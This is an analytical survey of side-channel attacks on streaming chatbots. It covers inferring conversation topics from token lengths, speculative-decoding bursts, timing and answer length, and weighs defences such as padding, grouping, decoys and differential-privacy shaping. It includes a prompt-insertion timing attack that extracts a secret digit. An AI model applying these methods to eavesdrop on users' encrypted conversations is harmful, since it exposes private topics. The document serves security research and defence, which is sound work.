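Because style is important, it is hard to say how well the attack would have worked on real conversations. Weiss and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write questions on topics outside UltraChat and then answer them. The success rate on first segments fell from 53% to 28%, which the researchers attribute to the unfamiliar topics. But if GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the UltraChat answers, the new test also changed the writer, and part of the drop may come from the change in style.

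Chatbots' wording has changed since 2023, but their answers can still follow a formula. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to people seeking emotional support. A single template, an ordered set of steps such as validating feelings and giving advice, fitted 83 to 90% of the replies from language models and 60 to 83% in a separate sample. Human replies varied more. A fixed order of ideas helps an observer less than fixed wording does. But at least 95% of the replies from each of the six models also paraphrased something the person had written, so an observer who infers the answer may also learn private things the person wrote.

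### What counts as a success

All these success rates depend on the similarity threshold of 0.5, which came from the survey of 100 people. Each participant saw a private message and "what an attacker sees", then said whether the second revealed the content or topic of the first "in any way". The sample question paired "In order to register as a political party in New Zealand," with a version that replaced "register" with "function".

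This wording is easy to satisfy, since a reconstruction can reveal a topic in some way and still be wrong about everything the user cared about. For a pair just above the threshold, nearly half of the participants would probably have seen no breach of privacy, but the success rate counts it as a full success. The participants could also see which words were right because they had the original, which an observer would not have.

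The reconstruction that turned "liver function" into "sleep patterns" is a success for an observer who wants to know whether someone has been asking about alcohol, but an observer who wants to know about the person's health would be misled, with no sign of the error. More accurate measurement would not help, because the wrong words fit the lengths exactly. Only other evidence, such as a later sentence about hepatitis, could correct the mistake.

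Stock phrases can also raise the similarity score. One original began "I don't have personal experience in qualifying for a career option", and the reconstruction differed only in having "preparing" for "qualifying" and "change" for "option". Nine of the eleven words match and the similarity is 0.80, but five of the nine belong to the stock opening. The observer learns that the user asked about careers, which is much less than the score suggests.

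The stricter threshold of 0.9 removes many of these cases. The 27% of first segments that pass it include the nearly correct answer about divorce. Longer texts can still pass with important errors, as the answer about self-compassion did. The survey tested single sentences, so it does not directly support using the same threshold on answers with a dozen segments.

A fixed threshold is even less informative when all the conversations are about similar things. Zhang and colleagues kept the 0.5 test for medical and legal chatbots, where just retrieving a similar answer from a database gave an average similarity of about 0.85. In *Detokenization Leaks* (2026), a study of traces in shared hardware, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues instead used an AI to judge whether two texts had equivalent meaning. It rejected one pair with a similarity of 0.53 but accepted another, at 0.45, in which "Fibromyalgia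 and Chronic Fatigue Syndrome" had become "Cyanobacteria and fungi".

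## Timing and token counts as signals, 2024 and 2025

Chatbot companies made changes in early 2024 that hid the lengths of individual tokens, but an observer could often still measure when tokens arrived and how many there were. Four studies over the following year tested what those measurements reveal. Three exploit a method of speeding up language models, and the fourth the length of the whole answer.

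### Drafting ahead

A language model normally runs once for every token it generates, but it can check several tokens that are already written in a single run. In *speculative decoding*, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once. The main model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, and replaces that one with its own. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token. Then the small model drafts again. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) reports that this can double a large model's speed.

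Suppose the small model drafts four tokens at a time and the answer is "As an AI language model, I cannot diagnose a rash."

| Round | Draft | What the main model sends | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Here are some common | As | 1 |
| 2 | an AI language model | an AI language model, | 5 |
| 3 | I can help with | I cannot | 2 |
| 4 | provide medical advice. | diagnose | 1 |
| 5 | a medical condition. | a rash | 2 |
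| 6 | . Please see a | . | 1 |

The main model runs six times instead of twelve. If each round takes 50 milliseconds and the service sends every token separately, one token arrives after 50 milliseconds, five arrive together after 100 and two after 150. If the service sends each round's tokens in one message, the observer sees small and large messages instead of bursts.

The speed depends on how often the main model accepts the draft. If it accepts each token with probability $a$, regardless of the others, a draft of $k$ tokens produces on average

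$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^k$$

tokens per round. With four-token drafts, that is 4.1 tokens when $a$ is 0.9 and 1.9 when $a$ is 0.5, so an easy passage would arrive about twice as fast as a hard one.

A burst marks text that the small model could predict, whether or not the wording is common. The word "language" is much rarer than "I", but it arrives in a burst because little else follows "As an AI". A list of the numbers from 1 to 50 would also arrive quickly, although few chatbot answers contain one.

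Which words are predictable also depends on where the drafts come from. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) tested LADE, which reuses word sequences from the model's own output, and REST, which looks up likely continuations in a store of earlier conversations. With REST, a burst means that the same words occur in the store, so looking for bursts comes close to a direct test for stock phrases.

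### Telling requests apart by timing

Carlini and Nasr ran open models on their own server with five speed-up methods, including speculative decoding. They tried to tell which of two requests a user had sent over an encrypted connection: the first 50 numbers in order, or 50 random numbers. They recorded the gaps between packets for 100 queries in advance, fitted a statistical model to the gaps for each request, and checked which of the two statistical models fitted a new recording better. This worked almost every time with all five methods. They requested only 150 tokens in each case, so the length of the answer couldn't reveal the request.

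A real observer would rarely know that a user had sent one of two exact requests, so the researchers also simulated conversations about either medical symptoms or programming, with ChatGPT writing the user's replies. After about ten messages, they could identify the topic 89.5 to 99.8% of the time, depending on the speed-up method, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers didn't know which methods OpenAI and Anthropic used. They first checked whether the companies' models answered easy requests, such as counting to 100, faster than hard ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 took the same time for both. A preview version released the following winter was 10% faster on the easy requests, and the April 2024 version was twice as fast on them.

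On GPT-3.5, the least vulnerable OpenAI model the researchers tested, timing distinguished the two number requests with 94.7% accuracy. The same attack on Claude 3 Opus was at first only 60% accurate, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, so the gaps between packets no longer lined up with individual tokens. But each token came in its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so the size of a packet showed how many tokens it held. When the researchers used this to correct the timings, accuracy rose to 100%.

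The attack was weaker on the ChatGPT website. The researchers requested short stories in ten languages and used the timings and sizes of the first 400 packets to identify the language. They were right 49% of the time for GPT-4 and 48% for GPT-4o, compared with 10% for guessing. From a single answer, they distinguished medical from programming questions 79% and 82% of the time, respectively. They used only 40 questions, each repeated 20 times. If the same questions appeared in both training and testing, the classifier may have learned to recognize some of the questions as well as the topics.

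Timing patterns can also go out of date. Over a month, the patterns Carlini and Nasr had recorded for Claude kept working, those for GPT-4 gradually became less useful, and those for GPT-3.5 suddenly stopped working, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

An attacker who can add text to someone's prompt can learn more, as with the compression attacks on web cookies. Carlini and Nasr put a secret number in a prompt, followed by a yes-or-no question about its first digit that only the large model could answer. The small model always drafted "no", so when the answer was "yes", the large model discarded the draft, which delayed the next token. After many automatic rewordings of the question, the delay revealed the answer 97% of the time in a test on open models.

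Sending tokens at a fixed rate removes the timing signal, as it did for keystrokes in 2001. The overhead is lower for tokens because the gaps between them don't vary much. The researchers estimate that sending one token every 80 milliseconds would add less than 10% to the traffic and delay each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds.

### Counting the tokens in each round

Busy networks and servers disturb arrival times, so Wei and colleagues relied mainly on message sizes, which show roughly how many tokens the model produced in each round. They imagined a medical chatbot that answers a known list of 50 questions about diseases, so a random guess at the question would be right 2% of the time. They ran each question up to 30 times, trained a classifier on the message sizes, and tested it on five new answers to each question.

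The results depend partly on the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses among likely tokens. At a higher temperature, the wording of the answer varies more between runs.

| Method | Source of the drafts | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 | Reworded questions, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REST | Stored conversations | 100% | 99.6% | 40% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% | 20% |
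| LADE | The model's own output | 91.6% | 61.2% | 18.8% |
| EAGLE | The main model's internal features | 77.6% | 24.0% | not tested |

The classifier was less accurate on reworded questions, which suggests that it mostly recognised particular answers. But it also learned something about the subject. When Wei and colleagues trained it on a separate list of 50 common diseases, it named a disease with symptoms similar to the right one 23 to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice from that list.

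The researchers ran EAGLE on a server more than 1,500 miles away, using vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. They identified 77.6% of the questions from packet sizes but only 14.4% from arrival times. In a simulation of heavy server load, accuracy from arrival times fell to 6.4%, but they report no change in accuracy from sizes. However, they calculated each round's size by adding up packets that arrived within 55 milliseconds of each other, so severe delays could plausibly affect this method too.

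A message's size depends on the lengths of its tokens as well as their number. To separate the two signals, Wei and colleagues padded every token to the same length. They could still identify more than half of the questions, so a defence that hides only token lengths still lets an attacker use the token counts.

Hiding the count as well takes much more padding. Padding every message to 1,024 bytes reduced the attack to guesswork but multiplied the text data by 230. Adding a random amount of padding, up to 48 bytes, brought the attack close to guesswork for LADE and BiLD while multiplying the data by five to eight, but REST still leaked about a third of the questions. Grouping the tokens from 20 rounds lowered the attack's accuracy to 9% for LADE and 11% for BiLD, but only to 52% for REST.

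Any user of a chatbot that runs REST could also collect pieces of other people's text by watching for bursts, because tokens that arrive together must come from REST's store of conversations. Asking for random paragraphs revealed about 70,000 different sequences in three hours, and asking for paragraphs with very common English words revealed about 190,000, because those words occur in so many of the stored phrases.

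### A strict definition of security

Cryptographers usually define secrecy by *indistinguishability*. In the version that Carlini and Nasr use, a user tosses a coin to decide whether to send a message with some property, such as being about medicine, or one without it. The observer records the encrypted conversation and guesses which it was. The observer's advantage is

$$\left|\,P(\text{correct guess}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right|,$$

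and a secure system keeps this close to zero for any property. For the two number requests to GPT-3.5, the advantage was 0.947 − 0.5 = 0.447.

Textbook definitions of secure encryption usually compare only messages of equal length, so a service can meet them and still fail a test that includes the sizes and timings of its packets. In *Wiretapping LLMs*, Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) built a framework for testing chatbot services that includes these signals, and used an attack to show that real streaming services fail the test.

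Their attack recovers the sizes of tokens and whether the server used a speed-up such as speculative decoding to produce them. In medical and financial applications, it inferred private attributes with 71 to 92% accuracy on vLLM and 50 to 90% on ChatGPT. The significance of these figures depends on the number of possible answers, since 50% accuracy is no better than guessing for a yes-or-no attribute but would be a serious leak with ten possibilities. Zhang and colleagues summarise the result as recovering about 70% of conversation topics.

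Passing an indistinguishability test would be a strong guarantee, because it rules out leaks that nobody has thought of yet. Failing it is weaker evidence of practical danger, since an observer who can tell ordered numbers from random ones may still learn nothing a user cares about. The coin toss also makes both kinds of message equally common. If only one conversation in a thousand had the property, and the observer classified 94.7% of each kind correctly, fewer than 2% of the conversations flagged would actually have it.

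### The length of the whole answer

An observer can learn something from the total number of tokens alone. *Time Will Tell* tests this on two tasks that companies give to language models, translation and text classification.

In translation, the signal comes from tokenisers that split some languages into more tokens than others. Suppose a user wants to translate "Where is the rash?", which is 18 bytes, with a tokeniser built mainly from European text. In the German "Wo ist der Ausschlag?", the first three words might each be one token. If "Ausschlag" takes three tokens and the question mark takes one, the total is seven. The Korean "발진이 어디에 있나요?" has nine characters of three bytes each. If seven of them are in the vocabulary and the tokeniser splits the other two into single bytes, the nine characters take 7 + 6 = 13 tokens. The two spaces and the question mark bring the total to 16.

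| Translation | Bytes | Tokens | Bytes per token | Bytes per byte of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 21 | 7 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Korean | 30 | 16 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

A longer German text could also have 16 tokens, but at 3 bytes each it would be about 48 bytes. The number of bytes per token therefore depends much more on the language than on the length of the text.

The researchers measured both ratios for 1,000 sentences in each language, then tried to identify the language of new translations by three models. With 50 requests from the same user, they were right 82.5% of the time for a model called Tower and about 77% and 81% for the other two. With one request to Tower, they were right 48% of the time. They always recognised Chinese, Russian and Korean in Tower's translations but sometimes confused related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese. Tower has the same vocabulary as Meta's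 Llama 2, and its Korean translations needed about twice as many tokens as those in other languages.

If a service sends the whole translation at once, the observer has to estimate the token count from the response time. The researchers tried this with a user's computer in Ohio and a server in Oregon that handled one request at a time. Replacing the token counts with response times changed the average accuracy by less than two percentage points.

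The correlation between response time and token count was only 0.37 for GPT-4o, compared with at least 0.987 for the open models. The researchers suggest speculative decoding, network congestion and other users' requests as possible reasons. If they are right about speculative decoding, it makes the total token count harder to estimate, even though it also creates revealing bursts.

In the sorting tasks, a model chose between two categories and then explained its choice. The explanations were often longer for one category than for the other. Google's Gemma 2, for example, wrote more when it judged two arguments "not similar" than when it judged them "similar". An observer who has tried the service can set a threshold for the number of tokens, adjusted for the length of the user's text, and use it to guess the category. Across 12 tasks, this method was right 63 to 67% of the time, compared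 with 50% by chance.

Developers often include worked examples in a prompt. When the examples gave longer explanations for the category that the model already tended to explain at greater length, the observer's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points on average. With such examples, the observer was right 86.9% of the time for GPT-4o using exact token counts and 74.7% using response times measured over the internet. When the examples gave longer explanations for the other category, the observer's average accuracy for Gemma 2 was only 55%.

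Setting a fixed length for the explanations is a defence that is easy to apply, but it doesn't always work. In three of the most vulnerable tasks, telling GPT-4o to write 60 words reduced the observer's accuracy from 88% to 62%. For Gemma 2, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

Newer models can also leak information through the length of their answers. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that responses from all six models it tested revealed a secret in their context to some extent, even after all digits were removed. Response length was the strongest clue for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, while wording was the strongest for other models.

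### What each signal can recover

Bursts and totals contain much less information than token lengths. Each token either ends a round of speculative decoding or doesn't, so a perfect record of the rounds gives at most one bit per token. If each token has about 3.7 bits of uncertainty in context, as in the Reddit stories, most of that uncertainty remains. Token lengths can give up to about 3.6 bits each, though usually less. A total gives about ten bits for the whole answer, even if all lengths up to 1,000 tokens are equally likely.

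Picking one question from a list of 50 takes only $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ bits. Bursts can therefore carry enough information to identify a known question very well, but too little to reconstruct an unfamiliar answer. Zhang and colleagues compared the token-length attack with the three attacks on speculative decoding and reported that only the token-length attack recovers an answer's text.

Combining signals could still help with reconstruction. "As an AI language model," and "It is an original novel," have the same token lengths, but the first is a stock phrase, and a small model is much more likely to predict the rest of it. If five tokens arrived together after the first token, an observer would have good reason to choose the stock phrase.

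Speculative decoding is still in use, so the principle behind the three attacks remains relevant. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSeek's public service now uses a related method, multi-token prediction, and *Speedbumps* (2026) examines how malicious prompts could make speculative decoding less efficient. The accuracy figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 are much less relevant now because they reflect how two companies ran those models in 2024.

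The leak from total length depends on text being generated one token after another, which *Mirage* still described as the normal process in November 2026. Newer tokenisers have probably weakened the clue to a text's language. But the ratio of bytes in a translation to bytes in the original doesn't depend on the tokeniser, and in the tests on Tower that ratio alone identified the language about 70% of the time.

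## Padding and grouping, and the topics still visible in 2025

A service that streams its answers can disguise the size, timing or number of its messages. Each disguise adds traffic or delay, and most hide only one of these three signals.

### The price of each defence

A chatbot that sends a 200-token answer one token at a time over ten seconds sends a token every 50 milliseconds. McDonald and Bar Or estimate that a token averages about 4.5 characters, so the text comes to about 900 characters. In an example from Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, the packet for "Port", the start of "Portugal", is 95 bytes long and the packet for "ug" is 93, so each packet has 91 bytes of overhead. With that overhead, the whole answer takes about 200 × (91 + 4.5) = 19,100 bytes.

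*Random padding* adds a random number of meaningless characters to each message. Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies and relays their web traffic, puts these characters in an extra field called "p", which the user's software ignores. The field holds between 2 and 37 characters in Cloudflare's example. If every number from 0 to 40 is equally likely, the average is 20, and the field's name and punctuation add 7 more. The answer's 200 messages therefore grow by an average total of 200 × 27 = 5,400 bytes.

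*Padding to a fixed size* adds characters to make every message the same length. If the text and padding always total 16 characters, the answer grows by 200 × (16 − 4.5 + 7) = 3,700 bytes. This adds fewer bytes than random padding because long tokens need little extra. A token of more than 16 characters would still stand out unless the server split it. With messages padded to 1,024 bytes, a size Wei and colleagues tested against speculative decoding, the answer would take up 204,800 bytes.

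*Grouping* saves traffic because several tokens share one wrapper. In groups of five, the answer needs 40 messages and 40 × (91 + 22.5) = 4,540 bytes. The first token of each group waits 200 milliseconds for the last, and the average wait per token is 100 milliseconds. Turning streaming off puts the whole answer in one group, which takes 991 bytes, but the user sees no text for ten seconds.

*Decoy messages* contain no text, and the user's software discards them. In McDonald and Bar Or's simulation, the server sends about two decoys for every real message, at random times and in realistic sizes. That makes 600 messages and 57,300 bytes.

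With *constant-rate sending*, which Song and colleagues recommended for keystrokes, the server must send messages slightly faster than the model produces tokens, or tokens pile up. At one message every 40 milliseconds, the server sends 250 messages of 114 bytes in ten seconds, including 50 dummies. The stream still stops when the answer ends, so an observer can tell how long the answer took. To hide that too, the server could keep sending for a minute after every question.

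| Defence | Messages | Bytes | Typical added delay | What an observer can still measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 19,100 | none | length and time of every token |
| Random padding, 0 to 40 characters | 200 | 24,500 | none | number and times of tokens, average length |
| Fixed size, 16 characters | 200 | 22,800 | none | number and times of tokens |
| Groups of five | 40 | 4,540 | 100 ms | length and time of each group, total length |
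| Two decoys per token | 600 | 57,300 | none | a blurred version of everything |
| Constant rate, stopping with the answer | 250 | 28,500 | about 20 ms | duration |
| Constant rate for one minute | 1,500 | 171,000 | about 20 ms | that the user asked something |

### Why random padding averages out

Random padding of 0 to 40 characters easily hides the difference between "of" and "the" in a single message. But an observer who wants only the topic can combine all 200 messages, and the random amounts then partly cancel out.

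Suppose a chatbot's legal answers have tokens averaging 5 characters and its casual answers have tokens averaging 4. In both, individual tokens vary around the average with a standard deviation of 3. The observer subtracts the average padding, which is easy to learn by using the service, and compares the average token length with 4.5. If the two averages differ by $\delta$ characters, the tokens have standard deviation $\sigma_L$ and the padding has standard deviation $\sigma_P$, the two kinds of answer lie

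$$d = \frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{\sigma_L^2+\sigma_P^2}}$$

standard deviations apart after $n$ tokens. For padding between 0 and 40 characters, $\sigma_P$ is about 11.8. Assuming that token lengths are independent and both kinds of answer are equally common, the observer would be right about this often:

| Tokens observed | No padding | Random padding | Fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 52% | 50% |
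| 200 | 99% | 72% | 50% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 90% | 50% |

If the range of the padding were doubled, the observer could still average it out with about four times as many tokens. A fixed size prevents this, because a thousand identical sizes reveal no more about the tokens' lengths than one does. The observer can still count the messages, though, so fixed sizes would not help if the legal answers were also longer than the others.

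### Why padding failed for web pages

Web researchers had run into both problems by 2012. In *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You*, Dyer, Coull and colleagues (2012) tested nine defences against an observer trying to tell which web page someone has opened through an encrypted tunnel. The observer knows the page is one of 128 and has sixteen recordings of each to learn from. None of the defences worked. The figures below are for one of the two best classifiers, and the last row shows a tenth defence that the researchers designed to be as thorough as possible, whatever the overhead.

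| Defence | Extra traffic | Right page out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97.2% |
| Random padding, a new amount for each packet | 7% | 94.9% |
| Random padding, one amount for the whole visit | 7% | 90.6% |
| Every packet padded to the maximum size | 58% | 89.8% |
| Packet sizes imitating those of another page | 67% | 81.8% |
| Constant rate for at least ten seconds | 419% | 5.1% |

Choosing one random amount of padding for the whole visit worked better than choosing a new one for every packet, because per-packet randomness, as Dyer and colleagues put it, "averages out" during training and testing. The median page in their data took 256 packets and about 236,000 bytes. Separate random amounts of up to 248 bytes would make that total vary by only about 1,200 bytes, or half a percent. A single random amount could shift it by as much as 63,000 bytes if every packet had room for the padding.

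Padding every packet to the maximum size hides the individual sizes, but an observer can still count the packets. A web page usually consists of the same files on each visit, so its packet count hardly changes. Despite the best of the nine defences, a classifier that used only the total bytes in each direction told two pages apart 98% of the time and picked the right page out of 128 in 41% of cases.

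Even constant-rate sending leaked information when the researchers tried to reduce its overhead. In the setting with the least overhead, the stream ended as soon as the page had loaded. This added 94% to the traffic and six seconds to the loading time, but the classifier still identified the right page 27% of the time. Slow sending also exaggerated the differences in loading time between large and small pages.

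The test favoured the observer, who knew the full list of pages and never faced two pages loading at once or files already stored on the user's computer. Chatbot answers are also harder to recognise than web pages, because their wording and length change each time. But the number and timing of messages can still reveal the topic.

### Noise with a guarantee

In *NetShaper*, Sabzi, Vora and colleagues (2023) looked for a defense that would have less overhead than constant-rate sending and still work against future classifiers. Their system holds outgoing data in a queue. At regular intervals it measures the queue's length, adds a random number and sends that many bytes. If the random number is positive, NetShaper makes up the difference with dummy data, and if it is negative, some of the real data waits for the next interval.

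The random numbers provide *differential privacy*, a guarantee that researchers first developed for publishing statistics from databases without exposing anyone's record. Let $S$ and $S'$ be two streams, such as two videos, whose traffic differs by no more than a chosen number of bytes $\Delta$ within a set period. Let $M$ be the process that disguises them. For any set $R$ of traffic patterns that an observer might record,

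$$P[M(S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(S') \in R] + \delta .$$

$\delta$ is an allowance for failure, one in a million in the tests, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the guarantee. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, no pattern is more than about 2.7 times as likely with one video as with the other, apart from that allowance. An observer who started out thinking the two videos equally likely could become at most about 73% sure of either one. This holds for any method of analysis, even if the observer knows exactly how NetShaper works.

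The guarantee weakens as a stream gets longer, because the observer gets another noisy measurement to average in every interval. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 for five seconds of video, it rises to 8.9 over five minutes and 38.8 over an hour. At 8.9, the formula would allow an observer to be more than 99.9% sure. NetShaper therefore shares this weakness with random padding, but it lets an operator calculate how quickly the protection weakens.

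In practice, much less noise was enough. Sabzi and colleagues trained a classifier that identified videos from undisguised traffic more than 99% of the time. In a test with 40 videos, NetShaper defeated it with $\varepsilon$ as high as 1,000. Even at 200, the formula allows one video to be $e^{200}$ times as likely as another, which the researchers acknowledge is effectively no limit. They call the difference between the theory and the practical results a "huge gap". The guarantee covers the worst case, so it may greatly overstate what real observers can learn, but a better classifier could also close some of the gap.

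With four measurements, $\varepsilon = 1$ requires noise with a standard deviation of 18 megabytes per measurement, while $\varepsilon = 200$ needs less than 0.3 megabytes. Sharing the noise among many users reduces the overhead. NetShaper's overhead was about a thousandth that of a constant-rate system built for the peak load of 1,000 users.

Sabzi and colleagues tested videos and web pages, not chatbots, but their formula gives a rough cost for the 200-token answer. The standard deviation of the noise is

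$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}} .$$

If NetShaper measured the queue every quarter of a second, about 22 characters would arrive between measurements. The differences between two answers of the same length, added up over every interval, might total 300 characters. Hiding that difference with $\varepsilon = 1$ per measurement would require a $\sigma$ of about 1,600 bytes. The server would send some 25,000 bytes of dummy data over the ten seconds, nearly half the intervals would deliver no text, and the total $\varepsilon$ would still reach about 7. This would use less data than a minute of constant-rate sending, but the text would appear in irregular bursts.

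### The fixes of 2024

Companies responding to the token-length attack in early 2024 mostly needed to hide the lengths of individual tokens. Cloudflare chose random padding, which doesn't slow the text down and requires no changes to customers' software. It added the "p" field to Workers AI, its service for running models, and similar padding to AI Gateway, which relays answers from other companies' models. AI Gateway customers therefore got some protection even if the model's provider had done nothing. Anthropic, Perplexity and two smaller companies had not replied to the researchers after six weeks.

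Cloudflare's engineers reproduced the researchers' examples but found that accuracy "varied immensely" across other answers and models. They wrote that with padding, "the attacker essentially loses the required input signal". That is fair for an attack that needs each token's length, but not for an observer who can average over the whole answer.

OpenAI also fixed the flaw in 2024, but its programming interface was still leaking sizes in 2025. McDonald and Bar Or recorded traffic from OpenAI's models before the company introduced a new defence in August 2025. The models sent about one token per message, and message sizes alone were enough to recognise a topic with high accuracy.

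### Recognising one question

For Whisper Leak, McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft chose a single topic, the legality of money laundering. They had a language model write 100 versions of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?", and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 chatbot models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They inserted extra spaces at random places in the questions to stop the services from reusing stored answers.

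They then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart by the sizes and times of the encrypted messages. They reserved 20 of the 100 phrasings for testing, so a classifier could not succeed just by memorising the answers to particular phrasings. The test was still easier than an observer's task would be, because the money laundering questions were almost identical ("Is it illegal to conduct money laundering?" and "Is it illegal to engage in money laundering?"), and a random Quora question is rarely about anything similar. The test doesn't show whether the classifiers could distinguish money laundering from tax evasion, or recognise a user who wanted help with a novel about a money launderer.

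The researchers scored the classifiers by the *area under the precision-recall curve*. A classifier gives each conversation a score, and the observer flags those above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more target conversations (higher recall), but usually a smaller share of the flags are correct (lower precision). The area summarises precision across all levels of recall. It is 100% if every target conversation scores higher than every non-target conversation. Random guessing gets about 46% here, because targets made up about 46% of the recordings.

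According to the paper's text, the best classifier for each model gave an area above 98% for 17 of the 28 models, but the paper's table has 13 at 98.0% or higher and 17 above 97%. Mistral Large had the highest, at 100.0%. Google's Gemini models ranged from 82 to 84%, and Amazon's two Nova models scored 71% and 78%. Each figure is the best result from nine combinations of classifier and measurements, so it probably slightly overstates how well an observer would do.

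Sizes were generally much more useful than times. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave 100.0% and times alone at most 64%. Claude 3 Haiku, whose messages held about six tokens each, was an exception. For it, sizes and times gave about 80% separately and 91% together.

### One conversation in ten thousand

Nearly half the recordings in the test were about money laundering, but in real traffic such conversations would be rare. McDonald and Bar Or therefore calculated how well an observer could pick them out if there were 10,000 other conversations for each one. For 17 models, they report 100% precision at 20% recall, which means the observer could find a fifth of the conversations about money laundering without a false alarm.

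The size of the test can't support such a strong conclusion. McDonald and Bar Or don't give the following calculation, but it uses only their published figures. If $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r}{r + 10{,}000\,f}.$$

The paper doesn't say how many unrelated questions were in the test, but the precision figures imply a number. For four models, precision at 50% recall is 10.5%. Solving the formula for $f$ gives about one false alarm in 2,346. A fifth of the 11,716 Quora questions is 2,343, and that number also explains other entries in the table:

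| False alarms among 2,343 questions | Recall | Calculated precision | In the paper's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 100% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 20% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

A precision of 100% therefore means that the classifier raised no false alarms on about 2,343 questions. But if its true rate were one in 782, it would still have a 5% chance of getting through 2,343 questions without an error, since $(1 - 1/782)^{2343} \approx 0.05$. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce 12.8 false alarms. With 20% recall, the precision would be

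$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 12.8} \approx 1.5\%.$$

The data are thus compatible with a precision anywhere from about 1.5% to 100%. In the paper's table, Azure's version of GPT-4o mini has 1.5% precision at 20% recall, and a difference of three questions out of 2,343 separates that result from 100%. Showing with the same confidence that precision is at least 50% at that recall would have required about 150,000 unrelated questions without a false alarm. The researchers did collect a larger set for GPT-4o on Azure, with about 109,000 recordings of unrelated questions, but they used it to show that the classifiers improved with more training data.

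The lack of false alarms is better evidence across 17 models than it would be for one. However, all 17 tests took their unrelated questions from the same list, so none of them covered kinds of question missing from that list.

Even 1.5% precision could be valuable to some observers, because flagged conversations would be about 150 times as likely to concern money laundering as conversations picked at random. A government could use other means to investigate everyone flagged, although it would investigate about 64 other people for each person it was looking for.

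McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that they "extrapolate from test set performance to extreme imbalance" and recommend interpreting the results conservatively. Microsoft's announcement of the research also describes the figures as projections, limited by the amount and variety of the data. But just before that, it says that a government or internet provider watching a popular chatbot "could reliably identify users asking questions about specific sensitive topics". The test shows that the topic is visible in the traffic, but it doesn't show that an observer could reliably pick out a conversation on that topic among 10,000 others.

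### Testing the defences

McDonald and Bar Or tested padding, grouping and decoys on versions of GPT-4o mini. They chose this model for their summary because it was easy to attack and hard to protect.

| Defence | How they tested it | Area before | Area after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | live, on Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Groups of five tokens | simulated, on OpenAI recordings | 98.2% | 94.8% |
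| Decoys | simulated, on OpenAI recordings | 98.1% | 93.3% |

These reductions in area are small, but the area is a poor guide to the danger when targets are rare. In the main test, GPT-4o mini on Azure had an area of 93.4% without any defence, close to the 92.9% it had with padding. Yet even without a defence, its precision at 10% recall was only 2.3% when other conversations outnumbered targets 10,000 to one. A few mistakes near the top of the ranking barely change the area, but when targets are rare they can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. The researchers did not publish precision figures for the defended traffic, so the practical effect of the defences is uncertain.

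Results can also change between recordings. Without padding, the area for this model on Azure was 93.4% in the main test and 97.5% in the padding test, a difference almost as large as the effect of the padding.

Grouping worked better on most of the other models. McDonald and Bar Or conclude that groups of five or more remove most of the risk, though they couldn't explain why GPT-4o mini benefited so little. Among services that already grouped tokens, Alibaba's Qwen models sent about 4.4 tokens per message and still had areas of 99%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 and had an area of 83.5%, well above guessing. With groups that large, the 200-token answer would arrive in four messages, so the remaining clues are probably the answer's total length and the time it took.

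The effect of decoys also varied. For attacks using sizes alone, decoys reduced the area from 90.0 to 72.1% for Grok 3 mini but left it at about 81% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The decoys doubled or tripled the traffic, which McDonald and Bar Or consider more acceptable to providers than delaying the text.

### The fixes of 2025

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying the companies in June 2025 and published in November. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other companies declined to act, and several never replied despite repeated messages.

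OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation" to its streamed messages, and Microsoft copied the idea on Azure. Mistral used a field called "p", like Cloudflare's. Microsoft describes the "obfuscation" field as random text of variable length, which sounds like ordinary random padding. But OpenAI's reference for programmers says the random characters are added "to normalize payload sizes", which suggests a fixed size.

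A GPT-5 answer about *The Lord of the Rings* from November 2025 fits OpenAI's description. The token "J" came with 11 characters of padding, " the" with 8 and " Tolkien" with 4, so text and padding totaled 12 characters each time. The opening and closing messages fit the same pattern if the server rounds each message up to a multiple of 16 bytes. If OpenAI generally does this, an observer can't recover the lengths of most tokens by averaging, but can still count and time the messages and notice unusually long tokens.

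Microsoft says it has verified that Azure's defence reduces the attack to a level it no longer considers a practical risk. Microsoft is judging its own product, and the published area of 92.9% shows that the topic still affected the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or attribute the remaining leak to timing and to the way sizes add up over an answer. They say better attacks could change the assessment.

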